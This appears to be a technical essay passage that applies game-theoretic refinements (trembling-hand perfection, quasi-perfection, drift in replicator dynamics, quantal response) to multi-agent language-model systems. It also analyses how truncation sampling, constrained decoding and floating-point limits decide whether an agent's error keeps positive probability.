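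Suppose players 1 and 3 each err 1% of the time, independently. If player 1 passes by mistake, player 3 still picks down with probability 0.99. Forwarding then has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 for player 2, while stopping gives 1. Player 2's plan to stop remains worse than forwarding as the errors become rarer, so the equilibrium isn't perfect.

Suppose instead that players 1 and 3 err together in 0.8% of plays and that each errs alone in another 0.2%. Each still errs 1% of the time overall. But when player 1 passes by mistake, player 3 now picks up in 80% of cases, so forwarding is worth only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and stopping is better. Player 2's best choice therefore differs between the two scenarios, even though both have full support and the same individual error rates. Agents that run on the same model and misread the same instruction might err together like this, but how often they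 do has to be measured.

Blume and colleagues identify two conditions that perfection adds in games with three or more players. Any two players must agree about how a third is likely to err, and each player must treat the others' errors as independent, even the very unlikely ones. Without these conditions, their model yields all the equilibria in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. They call the independence condition stringent and doubt that decision theory alone can justify it.

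Allowing linked errors creates a problem, because a player's own error is then evidence about the others' errors. In the second scenario, if player 1 notices that it passed by mistake, it should conclude that player 3 has probably erred too. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) traces this problem to Myerson's 1986 concept, which allows correlated mistakes but does not tell players about their own. Dhillon and Mertens objected in 1996 that players could then hold beliefs about others' mistakes that conflict with their information. A language-model agent usually has a record of its own actions in its context, but whether it recognises one of them as an error is less certain.

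### Errors in an agent's own later steps

In van Damme's example, where a player can keep a decision or hand it over, that player's own later errors could make a weakly dominated plan the better one. Mertens (1995), in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*, gives a game in which both players face such errors. They vote on which of them should perform a simple task, and both get 1 if it is done correctly and 0 otherwise.

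The ballot is secret. If both players vote for the same player, that player performs the task. If each votes for themselves, a fair coin toss decides who performs it, and the winner doesn't learn that there was a toss. If each votes for the other, the task goes to someone else, who never makes a mistake.

A player can plan to vote for themselves and then do the task correctly. If the other player would also do it correctly, this plan and voting for the other player both give 1. If the other player votes for themselves and would botch the task, this plan gives a half chance of success and voting for the other player gives none. The plan therefore weakly dominates voting for the other player.

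Suppose player 1 gets the task wrong 2% of the time and player 2 gets it wrong 1% of the time, even though both intend to do it correctly. Both players receive the same payoff, so each cell of the table has only one number.

| | Player 2 votes for player 2 | Player 2 votes for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 votes for player 1 | 0.985 | 0.98 |
| Player 1 votes for player 2 | 0.99 | 1 |

In both columns, player 1 does better by voting for player 2. Given that vote, player 2 does better by voting for player 1. Each therefore votes for the other, and the task always succeeds. Dividing both error rates by a thousand would not change which votes are better. In every perturbed game, at least one player is at least as likely as the other to botch the task, and that player should vote for the other. Every perfect equilibrium of the game's multi-step form therefore contains a weakly dominated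 vote.

This happens because Selten analyses games with several steps using the "agent normal form", which he devised in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. It replaces each player with a team that has one member for each decision point, all sharing that player's payoffs. The member that votes cannot control the member that later performs the task, so it treats that member's errors like anyone else's.

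Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984) drops this symmetry by having players disregard their own future errors. In the voting game, if player 2 votes for themselves, player 1 expects success with probability 0.995 from voting for themselves and 0.99 from voting for player 2. If player 1 votes for themselves, player 2 expects 0.99 from voting for themselves and 0.98 from voting for player 1. A player who gets the other's vote expects certain success either way. Each player therefore votes for themselves, and neither uses a weakly dominated strategy.

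Mertens argues that the quasi-perfect concept may be better for this reason. It suits a player who is sure of their own play and slightly unsure of everyone else's. But if both players do err at the rates in the table, voting for themselves gives them 0.985, while the weakly dominated votes would give them 1.

Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, find this overconfidence odd even when there is only one player. In their example, the player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or continue to a second choice between 1 and 0. Quasi-perfection permits continuing because the player expects to choose correctly, but continuing adds a chance of error and brings no benefit. A software agent takes a similar risk when it retypes a finished record before saving it.

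In their alternative, the player considers their own future errors but treats them as infinitely less likely than the combined errors of everyone else. The player then takes the 1 immediately, while the voters in Mertens' game still vote for themselves. Blume and Meier prove that every finite game in which players forget nothing has such an equilibrium. They also note that perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria are the same for almost all payoffs, so the dispute concerns games with special payoffs such as exact ties. These ties matter a great deal to the argument about sampling noise because they are what make an action weakly rather than strictly dominated.

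The same problem arises in the validation game if the check can fail. Suppose the check is a language model rewriting the record, and the rewritten record is wrong 2% of the time, whatever agent 2 sent. If 1% of incoming records are malformed, the expected payoff is 0.98 for checking and 0.99 for skipping. Halving both error rates gives 0.99 and 0.995, so skipping is still better. An agent that followed the quasi-perfect rule would ignore its own errors and check anyway.

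Whether skipping is still weakly dominated in this example depends on whether a bad rewrite counts as a slip or as part of the policy. If it is a slip, the plan to check and rewrite correctly still weakly dominates skipping, even though an agent that tries to carry out that plan does worse. If it is part of the policy, skipping has the higher payoff whenever the incoming record is good, so it isn't weakly dominated.

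## The view that weakly dominated behaviour survives noise

A fixed tremble rate gives agent 1 a permanent reason to check records. But if agent 2 is also learning, it learns to produce fewer malformed records, because they lower its own payoff. Agent 1's reason to check then fades, perhaps before it has much effect on what agent 1 learns.

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) models this kind of learning, and *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1999) treats it more generally. *A Model of Evolutionary Drift* (Uriarte, 2003) describes these models as perturbing the process by which players learn the game, whereas Selten perturbed the game itself. When payoff differences are tiny, forces other than payoff can decide what players end up doing, and the change these forces produce is called drift.

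Drift matters most among equilibria that differ only in what a player would do in situations that never arise. These equilibria form connected sets, and payoff differences don't move players from one equilibrium to another within a set. In one such set in the validation game, records are good and the rate of skipping can take any value. Binmore and Samuelson argue that small perturbations can determine whether a set like this is stable, and they give a sufficient condition for drift to create a stable resting point near it.

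### The ultimatum game

Gale and colleagues studied a bargaining game in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

In their version the sum is 40 units, and the proposer can offer any whole number from 1 to 40. A responder's strategy is a threshold, the lowest offer the responder would accept. A threshold of 1 weakly dominates every other threshold. For instance, a responder with a threshold of 9 does as well as one with a threshold of 1 when the offer is 9 or more, but gets nothing from lower offers, which the other responder would accept.

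Every offer that equals the responder's threshold is part of a Nash equilibrium, but only the equilibrium with an offer of 1 and a threshold of 1 survives Selten's test. If the threshold is 9, the proposer keeps 31 by offering 9, gets nothing by offering less, and gives money away by offering more. The responder loses nothing by refusing offers below 9 because nobody makes them.

People in laboratory experiments regularly refuse low offers. Gale and colleagues asked whether trial-and-error learning could sustain such refusals even when proposers keep making low offers by mistake.

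### Noise in the learning process

Their model has a large population of proposers and another of responders. If xᵢ is the share of proposers who offer i, πᵢ is that offer's expected payoff and π̄ is the proposers' average payoff, the share changes at the rate

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

This is the replicator equation, which comes from biology. An offer that earns more than average becomes more common, and the larger the difference, the faster this happens. The equation also describes some kinds of learning. Gale and colleagues derive it from a model in which an agent copies a randomly chosen member of its own population when its payoff falls below a target.

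A strategy that dies out under this equation can never return, so the equation alone might protect refusals artificially by removing low offers. Gale and colleagues therefore added noise. A fraction δ of agents mistake the game for a different one and learn a strategy that suits that game instead. The equation becomes

xᵢ′ = (1 − δ)xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) + δ(θᵢ − xᵢ),

where θᵢ is the share of mistaken agents who choose i. In most of the calculations θᵢ is 1/40 for every strategy. Responders follow the same kind of equation with their own noise level. Every offer now keeps a positive share, as it does in Selten's perturbed games.

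The calculations began with all 40 strategies equally common in each population. The table shows the offer nearly all proposers made once the strategies' shares stopped changing.

| Proposers' noise | Responders' noise 0.1 | Responders' noise 0.01 | Responders' noise 0.001 | Responders' noise 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
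| 0.0001 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

When the two populations are equally noisy, the offer settles at 7, and cutting both noise levels by a factor of 1,000 doesn't change it. The offer reaches 1 only when responders are about a hundred times less noisy than proposers. Shrinking the noise therefore doesn't necessarily lead to the perfect equilibrium, even though every strategy remains in use.

Refusing low offers can survive because responders rarely receive them. A responder who would refuse 4 loses payoff only when offered 4, and few proposers offer that once it is unprofitable. Meanwhile, mistaken responders keep arriving with thresholds spread over the whole range. If these arrivals outweigh the slight disadvantage of refusing, enough high thresholds remain to deter low offers. Few are needed, because a proposer who cuts an offer from 9 to 8 gains only 1 if the responder accepts, keeping 32 instead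 of 31. The cut lowers the proposer's expected payoff if more than about 3% of responders refuse it.

Even when offers end at 1, they may take a long time to get there. With proposers' noise at 0.01 and responders' at 0.0001, offers first settle near 9 and only later fall to 1. Stopping the calculation early would give the wrong final outcome, but might correctly show what agents do after a realistic amount of learning.

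Gale and colleagues caution against attaching much importance to the figure of 9, since other assumptions about the noise give other offers. But refusals survive in other models too. In computer simulations of three ultimatum games, weakly dominated strategies showed no tendency to disappear, with or without mutation.

### A version with two offers

To see why relative noise matters, Gale and colleagues reduced the game to a high offer, which the responder always accepts, and a low offer, which the responder may refuse. The proposer's payoff comes first in each cell.

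| | Responder would accept a low offer | Responder would refuse a low offer |
|---|---|---|
| High offer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Low offer | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let h be the share of proposers who make the high offer and q the share of responders who would accept the low one. A low offer has an expected payoff of 3q, so the high offer is better whenever q is below two thirds. With noise levels δₚ for proposers and δᵣ for responders, and mistaken agents choosing each strategy half the time, the equations for small noise are approximately

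h′ = h(1 − h)(2 − 3q) + δₚ(½ − h)

q′ = q(1 − q)(1 − h) + δᵣ(½ − q).

In the second equation, the payoff term pushes responders towards accepting low offers, but its strength is proportional to the share of such offers, 1 − h. The noise term pushes responders towards an even split between accepting and rejecting, where the proposer's best choice is the high offer.

Suppose nearly all proposers make the high offer. Setting h′ to zero gives the share of low offers that noise keeps in circulation, δₚ / (2(2 − 3q)). Putting this into the second equation and setting q′ to zero gives

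δᵣ/δₚ = q(1 − q) / ((2 − 3q)(2q − 1)).

For q between a half and two thirds, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, the equation has no solution, and the population approaches the perfect equilibrium as the noise vanishes. Above that ratio, a second stable outcome appears, in which many responders would refuse a low offer. The population's starting point determines which outcome it reaches.

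At a ratio of 10, for example, about 47% of responders would refuse in this second outcome. If proposers' noise is 0.001 and responders' noise is 0.01, only about one proposer in 800 makes a low offer, so refusing lowers a responder's average payoff by little more than 0.001 per game. The responders' noise is large enough to offset that loss.

The result also depends on the payoffs. If an accepted low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, low offers would be worthwhile even if half the responders refused them, and the population would always approach the perfect equilibrium. The learning rule must also respond gradually to payoffs. Gale and colleagues exclude learners who all switch to the best reply at the slightest payoff difference, because drift could not outweigh even a tiny difference for such learners.

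The full game has 39 imperfect equilibria, so a model with two offers may leave something out. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that such models are more useful when tied explicitly to the full game, and identifies a separate two-offer game within the full game for each imperfect equilibrium.

### Errors that disappear before they can teach

The validation game has the same mechanism, and here the noise-free equations can be solved exactly. Let x be the share of a, skipping the check, in agent 1's behaviour, and let y be the share of d, malformed records, in agent 2's. Skipping has an expected payoff of 1 − y and checking has one of 1, so agent 1's average payoff is 1 − xy. The replicator equation gives

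x′ = x((1 − y) − (1 − xy)) = −x(1 − x)y.

The game is symmetric, so the same steps for agent 2 give

y′ = −y(1 − y)x.

Both bad actions become rarer whenever both occur. But agent 1 stops learning when y reaches zero, and agent 2 stops when x does. To find which happens first, divide the first equation by −(1 − x) and the second by −(1 − y). Both right-hand sides become xy, so the logarithms of 1 − x and 1 − y always grow at the same rate. Their difference never changes, and therefore neither does the ratio

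(1 − x)/(1 − y).

Suppose agent 1 starts by skipping half the time and agent 2 by sending a malformed record 1% of the time. The ratio is 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. Once learning has removed nearly all the malformed records, 1 − x must be about 0.505, so agent 1 still skips about 49.5% of the time and its weakly dominated behaviour has hardly declined.

Agent 2 adjusts much faster than agent 1. At first, when about half of its malformed records go in unchecked, agent 2 halves its error rate about every 1.4 units of time. If agent 2's error rate stayed at 1%, agent 1 would need about 460 units of time to reduce its skipping from 50% to 1%.

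Both x and y go to zero only when they start out equal. If agent 2 begins with more errors than agent 1, agent 1 learns to check while agent 2 keeps sending some malformed records, which no longer matter because agent 1 repairs them.

Larger losses can change the outcome. Suppose an unchecked malformed record lowers agent 1's payoff by L and agent 2's by only 1. From the same starting point, agent 1 ends up skipping about 45% of the time if L is 10 and 17% if L is 50. If L is 100, agent 1 learns to check before malformed records disappear. The weakly dominated action therefore survives because agent 2 learns quickly relative to agent 1, and a sufficiently harmful error can reverse that.

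Adding noise to both agents' learning keeps some malformed records in circulation, but it also keeps reintroducing skips. Suppose mistaken agents choose each action half the time, agent 1's noise level is δ₁ and agent 2's is δ₂. If agent 2 is the less noisy of the two and both noise levels are very small, agent 1's share of skips settles close to

(1 − r)/(2 − r), where r = δ₂/δ₁.

This is 47% if agent 2 is a tenth as noisy as agent 1, and 33% if it is half as noisy. If the agents are equally noisy, the rates of both bad actions approach zero as the noise does. The ratio of the noise levels again determines whether they persist, although the validation game requires a smaller imbalance than the two-offer game.

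### Why strict dominance is different

Other results appear to contradict this view. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2010), in *The Emergence of Rational Behavior in the Presence of Stochastic Perturbations*, prove that dominated strategies die out however large the random disturbances to payoffs, including strategies that become dominated only after others have been deleted. Their learners keep a running total of each strategy's payoffs and apply softmax to the totals. Without disturbances, this rule produces exactly the replicator equation.

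Their theorem, however, concerns strict dominance. *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Cabrales, 2000) likewise shows that lasting shocks do not prevent the elimination of strictly dominated strategies, including strategies that become strictly dominated after others are deleted. Neither result covers skipping the check, which is not strictly dominated because it does as well as checking whenever the record is good.

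The log odds on skipping, ln(x/(1 − x)), change at a rate equal to the payoff of skipping minus the payoff of checking. If skipping were always worse by at least some fixed amount c, the log odds would fall by at least c per unit of time, and x would go to zero. Random disturbances also accumulate in the log odds, but they partly cancel, so a steady disadvantage eventually exceeds them.

Under weak dominance, the disadvantage is y, which may go to zero. In the example that starts from x = 0.5 and y = 0.01, agent 1's log odds of skipping fall by only 0.02 in total, however long learning continues. Cutting skips from 50% to 1% would require a fall of 4.6. If agent 1's payoff readings were also noisy, the noise could soon outweigh the 0.02 fall and push its behaviour in either direction.

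*On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) extends the elimination of dominated strategies to a broader class of learning rules. But *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Imitation Dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) shows that even strictly dominated strategies can survive when agents learn by imitation. Its agents may meet several others before deciding whom to copy, and some ways of deciding give rare strategies an advantage unrelated to payoff. Two strategies with identical payoffs then tend to become equally common. Under some of these rules, a small penalty on one of them shifts the balance only slightly, so the penalised strategy survives even though it is always worse.

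### Errors that become rarer when they cost more

Gale and colleagues expected responders to be noisier than proposers because they have less at stake. An agent with many games to learn would pay more attention to those in which a mistake is expensive. In a second set of calculations, they therefore made each population's noise level depend on its stake S, the difference between the highest and lowest expected payoffs among its strategies:

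δ = αβ/(α + S).

Noise is β when nothing is at stake and falls as the stake grows, while α controls how large the stake must be to reduce the noise. When proposers offer 9, a responder's stake is about 9 and a proposer's is about 30. Gale and colleagues tried 16 combinations of α, between 0.01 and 10, and β, between 0.001 and 1. The offer settled at 9 every time, and responders were between 2 and 3.5 times as noisy as proposers.

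The outcome still depended on the starting point. In calculations with α = 1 and β = 0.1, if every responder began with the same threshold below 10 and proposers offered at least that much, the offer settled at that threshold. For example, a population that began with a threshold of 1 stayed at the perfect equilibrium, and one that began at 5 stayed at 5.

A variant of the validation game takes the idea further. Suppose a malformed record costs agent 2 one unit whatever agent 1 does, perhaps because an operator charges for each one. For agent 2, d is now strictly dominated. Let both agents choose by a logit rule, the softmax over expected payoffs used earlier, with a precision λ equal to 1/τ. Agent 2 sends a malformed record with probability

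y = 1/(1 + exp(λ)),

and agent 1, which loses y on average by skipping, skips with probability

x = 1/(1 + exp(λy)).

| Precision λ | Probability of a malformed record | Probability of skipping the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.441 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.492 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.4999 |

As λ rises from 1 to 10, agent 1 follows payoffs more closely but skips more often. Higher precision makes agent 1 more sensitive to the loss, but agent 2's errors become rarer much faster than that sensitivity grows, so λy shrinks. Agent 1 skips at least 43% of the time at every precision. At λ = 10, an unchecked malformed record would have to lower agent 1's payoff by about 10,000 units to bring skipping down to 1%.

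In the limit as λ grows, agent 2 always sends good records and agent 1 skips half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't perfect, because agent 1 uses a weakly dominated action. It isn't proper in Myerson's sense either, because the logit rule makes a slightly worse action almost as likely as the better one, while properness requires it to be far less likely.

Economists call a pair of mutually consistent logit choices like this a quantal response equilibrium. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) shows that logit equilibria approach a subset of Nash equilibria as the errors vanish, and that in generic games this selects a single equilibrium. The limit need not be perfect, as the validation game shows. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes an approach in which the random elements do not vanish,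 so an analyst can also study the skipping rate at a fixed λ.

The example only partly applies to token sampling, because token logits are not payoffs. Penalizing agent 2 for malformed records changes its error rate only if something, such as training, changes its logits. Otherwise, agent 1 still has a reason to check.

### When errors never fade

A defender of the sampling argument can therefore reply that agent 2 becomes perfect in the replicator example, while a model that samples its tokens may never do so. If malformed records never become rarer than some fixed rate ε and L is 1, agent 1's log odds on skipping keep falling by at least ε per unit of time, so skipping eventually disappears. The reply is correct for a learner affected only by payoffs, but the process takes longer as ε shrinks. Going from 50% skipping to 1% takes about 46,000 units of time at an error rate of one in 10,000,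 compared with 460 at one in 100.

Gale and colleagues similarly concede that they expect the perfect equilibrium to prevail in the "ultralong run", after random shocks have repeatedly knocked a population from one equilibrium to another, but they think this takes too long to explain laboratory behaviour. How long it takes depends on where the noise enters. In *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994), agents make mistakes while learning, so one stray agent can start a gradual move away from an equilibrium that would otherwise take many simultaneous errors to upset. The model covers simple symmetric games, most of them with two equilibria in which each player would lose by switching, so it gives no waiting time for the validation game.

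Drift in agent 1's own behaviour can also prevent skipping from disappearing, even if agent 2's error rate is constant. Let δ be the strength of the drift and θ the share of skipping towards which it pulls. Then

x′ = −εLx(1 − x) + δ(θ − x).

If θ is a half, the outcome depends only on how δ compares with εL, the expected loss from skipping.

| Drift compared with expected loss | Final share of skipping |
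|---|---|
| 10 times as strong | 47.5% |
| Equally strong | 29% |
| A tenth as strong | 5% |
| A hundredth as strong | 0.5% |

If drift is 0.0001, a permanent tremble rate of 0.01 therefore puts agent 1 close to always checking, but if drift is 0.1, the same rate barely affects it. Knowing that ε is positive isn't enough to predict which will happen.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that Gale and colleagues' result comes mainly from a bias in the direction of the noise. Responders who make mistakes choose a threshold evenly from 1 to 40, with an average of 20.5, so when most thresholds are low, the noise raises them far more often than it lowers them. In an alternative version, each mistake moves an agent a small distance from its current strategy, up or down with equal probability except near the ends of the range. Akdeniz and van Veelen found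 that similar offers and thresholds then required much more noise, and their illustrations use a noise level of 0.75 for this version and 0.15 for the original. They also found that the original model has several stable outcomes when noise is low, which makes any single predicted offer less informative.

The comparison with experiments counts against noise as the explanation for human refusals. The models predict that higher thresholds are steadily rarer, but the thresholds people choose in the laboratory do not follow that pattern. This does not affect the mathematics of drift, but it shows that an analyst cannot infer drift just from seeing weakly dominated behaviour, because some people may refuse low offers for other reasons.

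Uriarte raises the related objection that Binmore and Samuelson give little guidance on which perturbations to expect. In his model, some agents judge a strategy by how many others use it, and this kind of drift can stabilise equilibria that Binmore and Samuelson's drift does not.

In the validation game, drift could just as well help the check survive. If drift is as strong as the expected loss but pulls agent 1 towards a skip rate of 1% instead of 50%, agent 1 ends up skipping 0.5% of the time instead of 29%. A KL penalty, which keeps a language model near its starting distribution during training, could create such a pull. The direction of the pull would depend on how often the starting model skips.

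## Whether every action keeps a positive probability

The case for sampling noise depends on agent 2 sending a malformed record with positive probability. Softmax guarantees this if the program samples from the softmax distribution unchanged. But programs often change the distribution first, and the computer's arithmetic changes it slightly more.

Training gives the model a reason to keep every token possible. The model learns by predicting the next word of existing text, with a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 13.8 when p is one in a million, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue that models therefore hedge by spreading a little probability over the whole vocabulary. They describe the model's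 distribution as a mixture,

λ · P(x) + (1 − λ) · Q(x),

where P is the true distribution of the next word, Q is close to uniform, and λ is near 1.

This has the same form as the formula for Selten's lapses, with Q as the distribution during a lapse. The likeness is loose because the hedging is about which text comes next, not about how a decision is carried out. Hewitt and colleagues also call the mixture an idealized assumption. But they describe truncation as an attempt to remove Q and recover the words that have positive probability under P. If Q is the source of the trembles, developers who truncate are trying to remove them.

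### Truncation in a five-token example

Suppose agent 2 is about to write the month in a record that is otherwise correct, so this one token decides whether the record is good. The correct month is March. Assume the temperature is 1 and there are only five candidate tokens.

| Token | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 03 | 0.900 | Good record |
| 3 | 0.060 | Wrong format |
| March | 0.025 | Wrong format |
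| Mar | 0.010 | Wrong format |
| 04 | 0.005 | Right format, wrong month |

A wrong month damages the database as much as a wrong format does, so "04" also counts as a malformed record. Truncation changes the tremble rate as follows.

| Decoder | Tokens kept | Probability of a malformed record |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | All five | 0.100 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 03, 3, March | 0.086 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 03, 3 | 0.063 |
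| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 03 | 0 |

Top-k keeps three tokens with a combined probability of 0.985. The two besides "03" total 0.085, which becomes 0.085/0.985, or 0.086, after renormalisation. Top-p keeps two tokens, because the probability of "03" alone, 0.9, is below the threshold. Min-p keeps only "03", because no other token has at least a tenth of its probability, or 0.09. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) calls the surviving tokens the active set, which the decoder recomputes at every step.

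With top-k or top-p at these settings, agent 1 still loses something on average by skipping the check. With min-p or greedy decoding, it loses nothing here because every record is good.

The set of possible tokens can also depend on the temperature. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) points out that top-p and min-p admit more unlikely tokens as the temperature rises, because the distribution flattens. If the program applies a temperature of 2 before truncating, the five probabilities become 0.62, 0.16, 0.10, 0.066 and 0.046. Min-p now keeps every token above 0.062, so it removes only "04", and the chance of a malformed record rises from zero to 35%. Top-k keeps the same three tokens at any temperature.

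Truncation can also remove good actions. Hewitt and colleagues note that top-p may cut a word whose probability is almost 1 − p. For example, GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name", so a p of 0.95 rules out "was". Suppose agent 1 gives 0.96 to the tool that writes a record unchecked and 0.04 to the tool that checks it first. With p at 0.95, agent 1 always skips the check. If developers use the same setting in training, agent 1 never tries the check and cannot learn that checking has a higher payoff. Truncation then keeps the weakly dominated action in place, much as the replicator equation without noise never brings back a strategy that has died out.

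Over a long string, the effect on errors depends on the probability the model gives the right token at each position. In the earlier example of a 200-token record, that probability was 0.999 at every position, which gave a tremble rate of 0.18. Top-p at 0.95 or min-p at 0.1 would remove every wrong token and bring that rate to exactly zero. Top-k with k = 3 would keep two wrong tokens at each position, however unlikely they were. But if the model gives 0.7 to the right token and 0.3 to a wrong one at even a single position, all three methods keep both, and the tremble rate is at least 0.3.

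### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding removes tokens that would break a required format, however likely they are. The developer supplies a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a tool accepts and the values each field may take. Before each draw, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a string that fits the schema and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. Softmax then gives those other tokens a probability of exactly zero at every temperature.

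Suppose the schema allows only the months "01" to "12", which rules out "3", "March" and "Mar". The probability of "03" rises to 0.900/0.905, or 0.9945, and that of "04" rises to 0.0055. The schema therefore removes most of the errors but leaves "04", which all three truncation methods in the table removed. A decoder that applies the schema first and then top-p at 0.95 leaves only "03".

The check still has value if it compares the date with the original document, because it then catches "04". If it tests only the format, the schema already prevents every error the check could find, so skipping and checking have the same payoff in every case that can still arise. Skipping is then no longer weakly dominated, and an analyst should leave format errors out of the game.

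Many wrong actions fit a schema. Agent 1 may call the tool that writes records without checking them, since both tools' names are valid, or it may pass along the number of the wrong record. An operator can rule out skipping the check by offering agent 1 only the checking tool, which makes trembles unnecessary.

A schema can also make rare actions common. Suppose agent 1 starts a clarifying question with probability 0.999, calls the checking tool with probability 0.0006 and calls the writing tool with probability 0.0004. If the schema requires a tool call, rescaling raises the last two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Agent 1 then skips the check and writes 40% of the time, up from 0.04% without the schema.

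### Numerical limits

Even without truncation or a schema, a computer cannot represent arbitrarily small probabilities. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Software usually subtracts the top logit from every logit before exponentiating, so the top token's term is exp(0) = 1. If another token's logit is lower by g, its term is exp(−g/T), which rounds to zero once g/T passes about 103. Some systems save time by replacing numbers below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ with zero, which lowers the limit to about 87.

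At a temperature of 1, such a token would practically never appear anyway. But a low temperature magnifies the gap, so at T = 0.1 a g of 10.3 is enough to make the probability zero, even though a token with that gap comes up about once in 30,000 draws at T = 1.

The random draw often excludes unlikely tokens sooner. One method adds an independent Gumbel random number to each zᵢ/T and picks the token with the largest total. With perfect random numbers, this reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. An unlikely token is picked only if its random number is very large, and the chance that a Gumbel number exceeds x is about exp(−x) when x is large.

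According to the documentation for JAX, a numerical computing library, the largest possible Gumbel number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 16 by default. A more precise mode raises this to about 32 but takes roughly twice the computation. The number added to the top token cannot fall below about −4.6 in this format, so by default a token with g/T above about 21 can never be sampled. A token 30 logits below the top one, described in the case for sampling noise as extremely unlikely but possible, is therefore impossible in a sampler that uses this default.

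| Cause of the cut | g/T at which the probability becomes zero | Top token's odds against a token at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 to 1 |
| JAX's Gumbel numbers, default | About 21 | 10⁹ to 1 |
| JAX's Gumbel numbers, precise mode | About 37 | 10¹⁶ to 1 |
| 32-bit softmax, smallest numbers replaced | About 87 | 6 × 10³⁷ to 1 |
| 32-bit softmax | About 103 | 5 × 10⁴⁴ to 1 |

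Another method gives each token an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is the token's probability, then picks the token whose interval contains a uniform random number. A 24-bit random number can take only about 17 million values. The interval for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ usually falls between two of these values, so the token is never picked. In about 1 in 60 arrangements of the intervals, the token's interval contains one of the values, and the token is picked 60 times as often as it should be.

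The random number generator computes all its numbers from a seed, so the seed's size limits how many different texts one prompt can produce. With a 32-bit seed and everything else fixed, the limit is about 4.3 billion, however many strings have a positive probability in theory.

Rounding can also vary between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this variation from deliberate sampling and shows how it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. It cannot cause the model to choose a very unlikely token.

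In the five-token example, "04" has a g of only 5.2, so none of the numerical limits affects it at a temperature of 1. When an error is frequent enough to matter, truncation and schemas are the main things that can reduce its probability to zero.

### From token probabilities to action probabilities

Selten's condition applies to actions, and an action may correspond to many strings. Let S(a) be the set of strings that the surrounding program treats as action a. The probability of the action is

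Pr(a) = Σ p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every string s in S(a), and n is the number of tokens in s, including the end marker. Each factor also depends on the prompt and is the probability after masking, truncation and rounding.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes that drawing tokens one by one from the model's own distribution is equivalent to drawing whole strings from it. Truncation breaks this equivalence because it rescales the probabilities separately at each token, but a string's probability is still the product of its rescaled token probabilities.

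A string is impossible if any of its tokens has probability zero, but an action is impossible only if every string that produces it contains such a token. For example, if agent 2 can spoil a record with either a bad month or a missing bracket, a decoder that prevents only bad months still allows malformed records.

The probability of one string can also be much lower than the probability of the action it leads to. Suppose an agent's text has 100 places where two wordings are equally likely, and every version leads to the same tool call. Each version has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, but the tool call is certain.

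Other actions require one exact string. If a harmful command contains two unusual tokens, each with a probability of 0.001 given what came before, and the rest of the command is certain, its probability is 10⁻⁶. With five such tokens the probability is 10⁻¹⁵, and with twenty it is 10⁻⁶⁰. These figures assume that each unusual token stays improbable after the earlier ones appear, which is often false.

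### Possible and ever observed

Google's traffic gives a practical sense of these numbers. Its model APIs, which developers use to run its models, process 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 1.4 quadrillion in 30 days. AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* reports the per-minute figure from Alphabet's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026. In May, *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) put the APIs at roughly 19 billion tokens a minute and all of Google's products together at over 3.2 quadrillion a month.

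The table uses the API figure. The middle column counts every token as a separate chance to take the action, which greatly overstates the number of chances. The last column counts one chance per 1,000 tokens.

| Probability of the action | Expected occurrences in 30 days, one chance per token | Expected occurrences in 30 days, one chance per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 billion | 1.4 million |
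| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.4 | 0.0014, or about one in 60 years |
| 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |

Even the last column may be too high, because the tokens that a service processes include the user's input, which the model doesn't sample. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objected that an earlier figure from Google mostly reflects computing effort.

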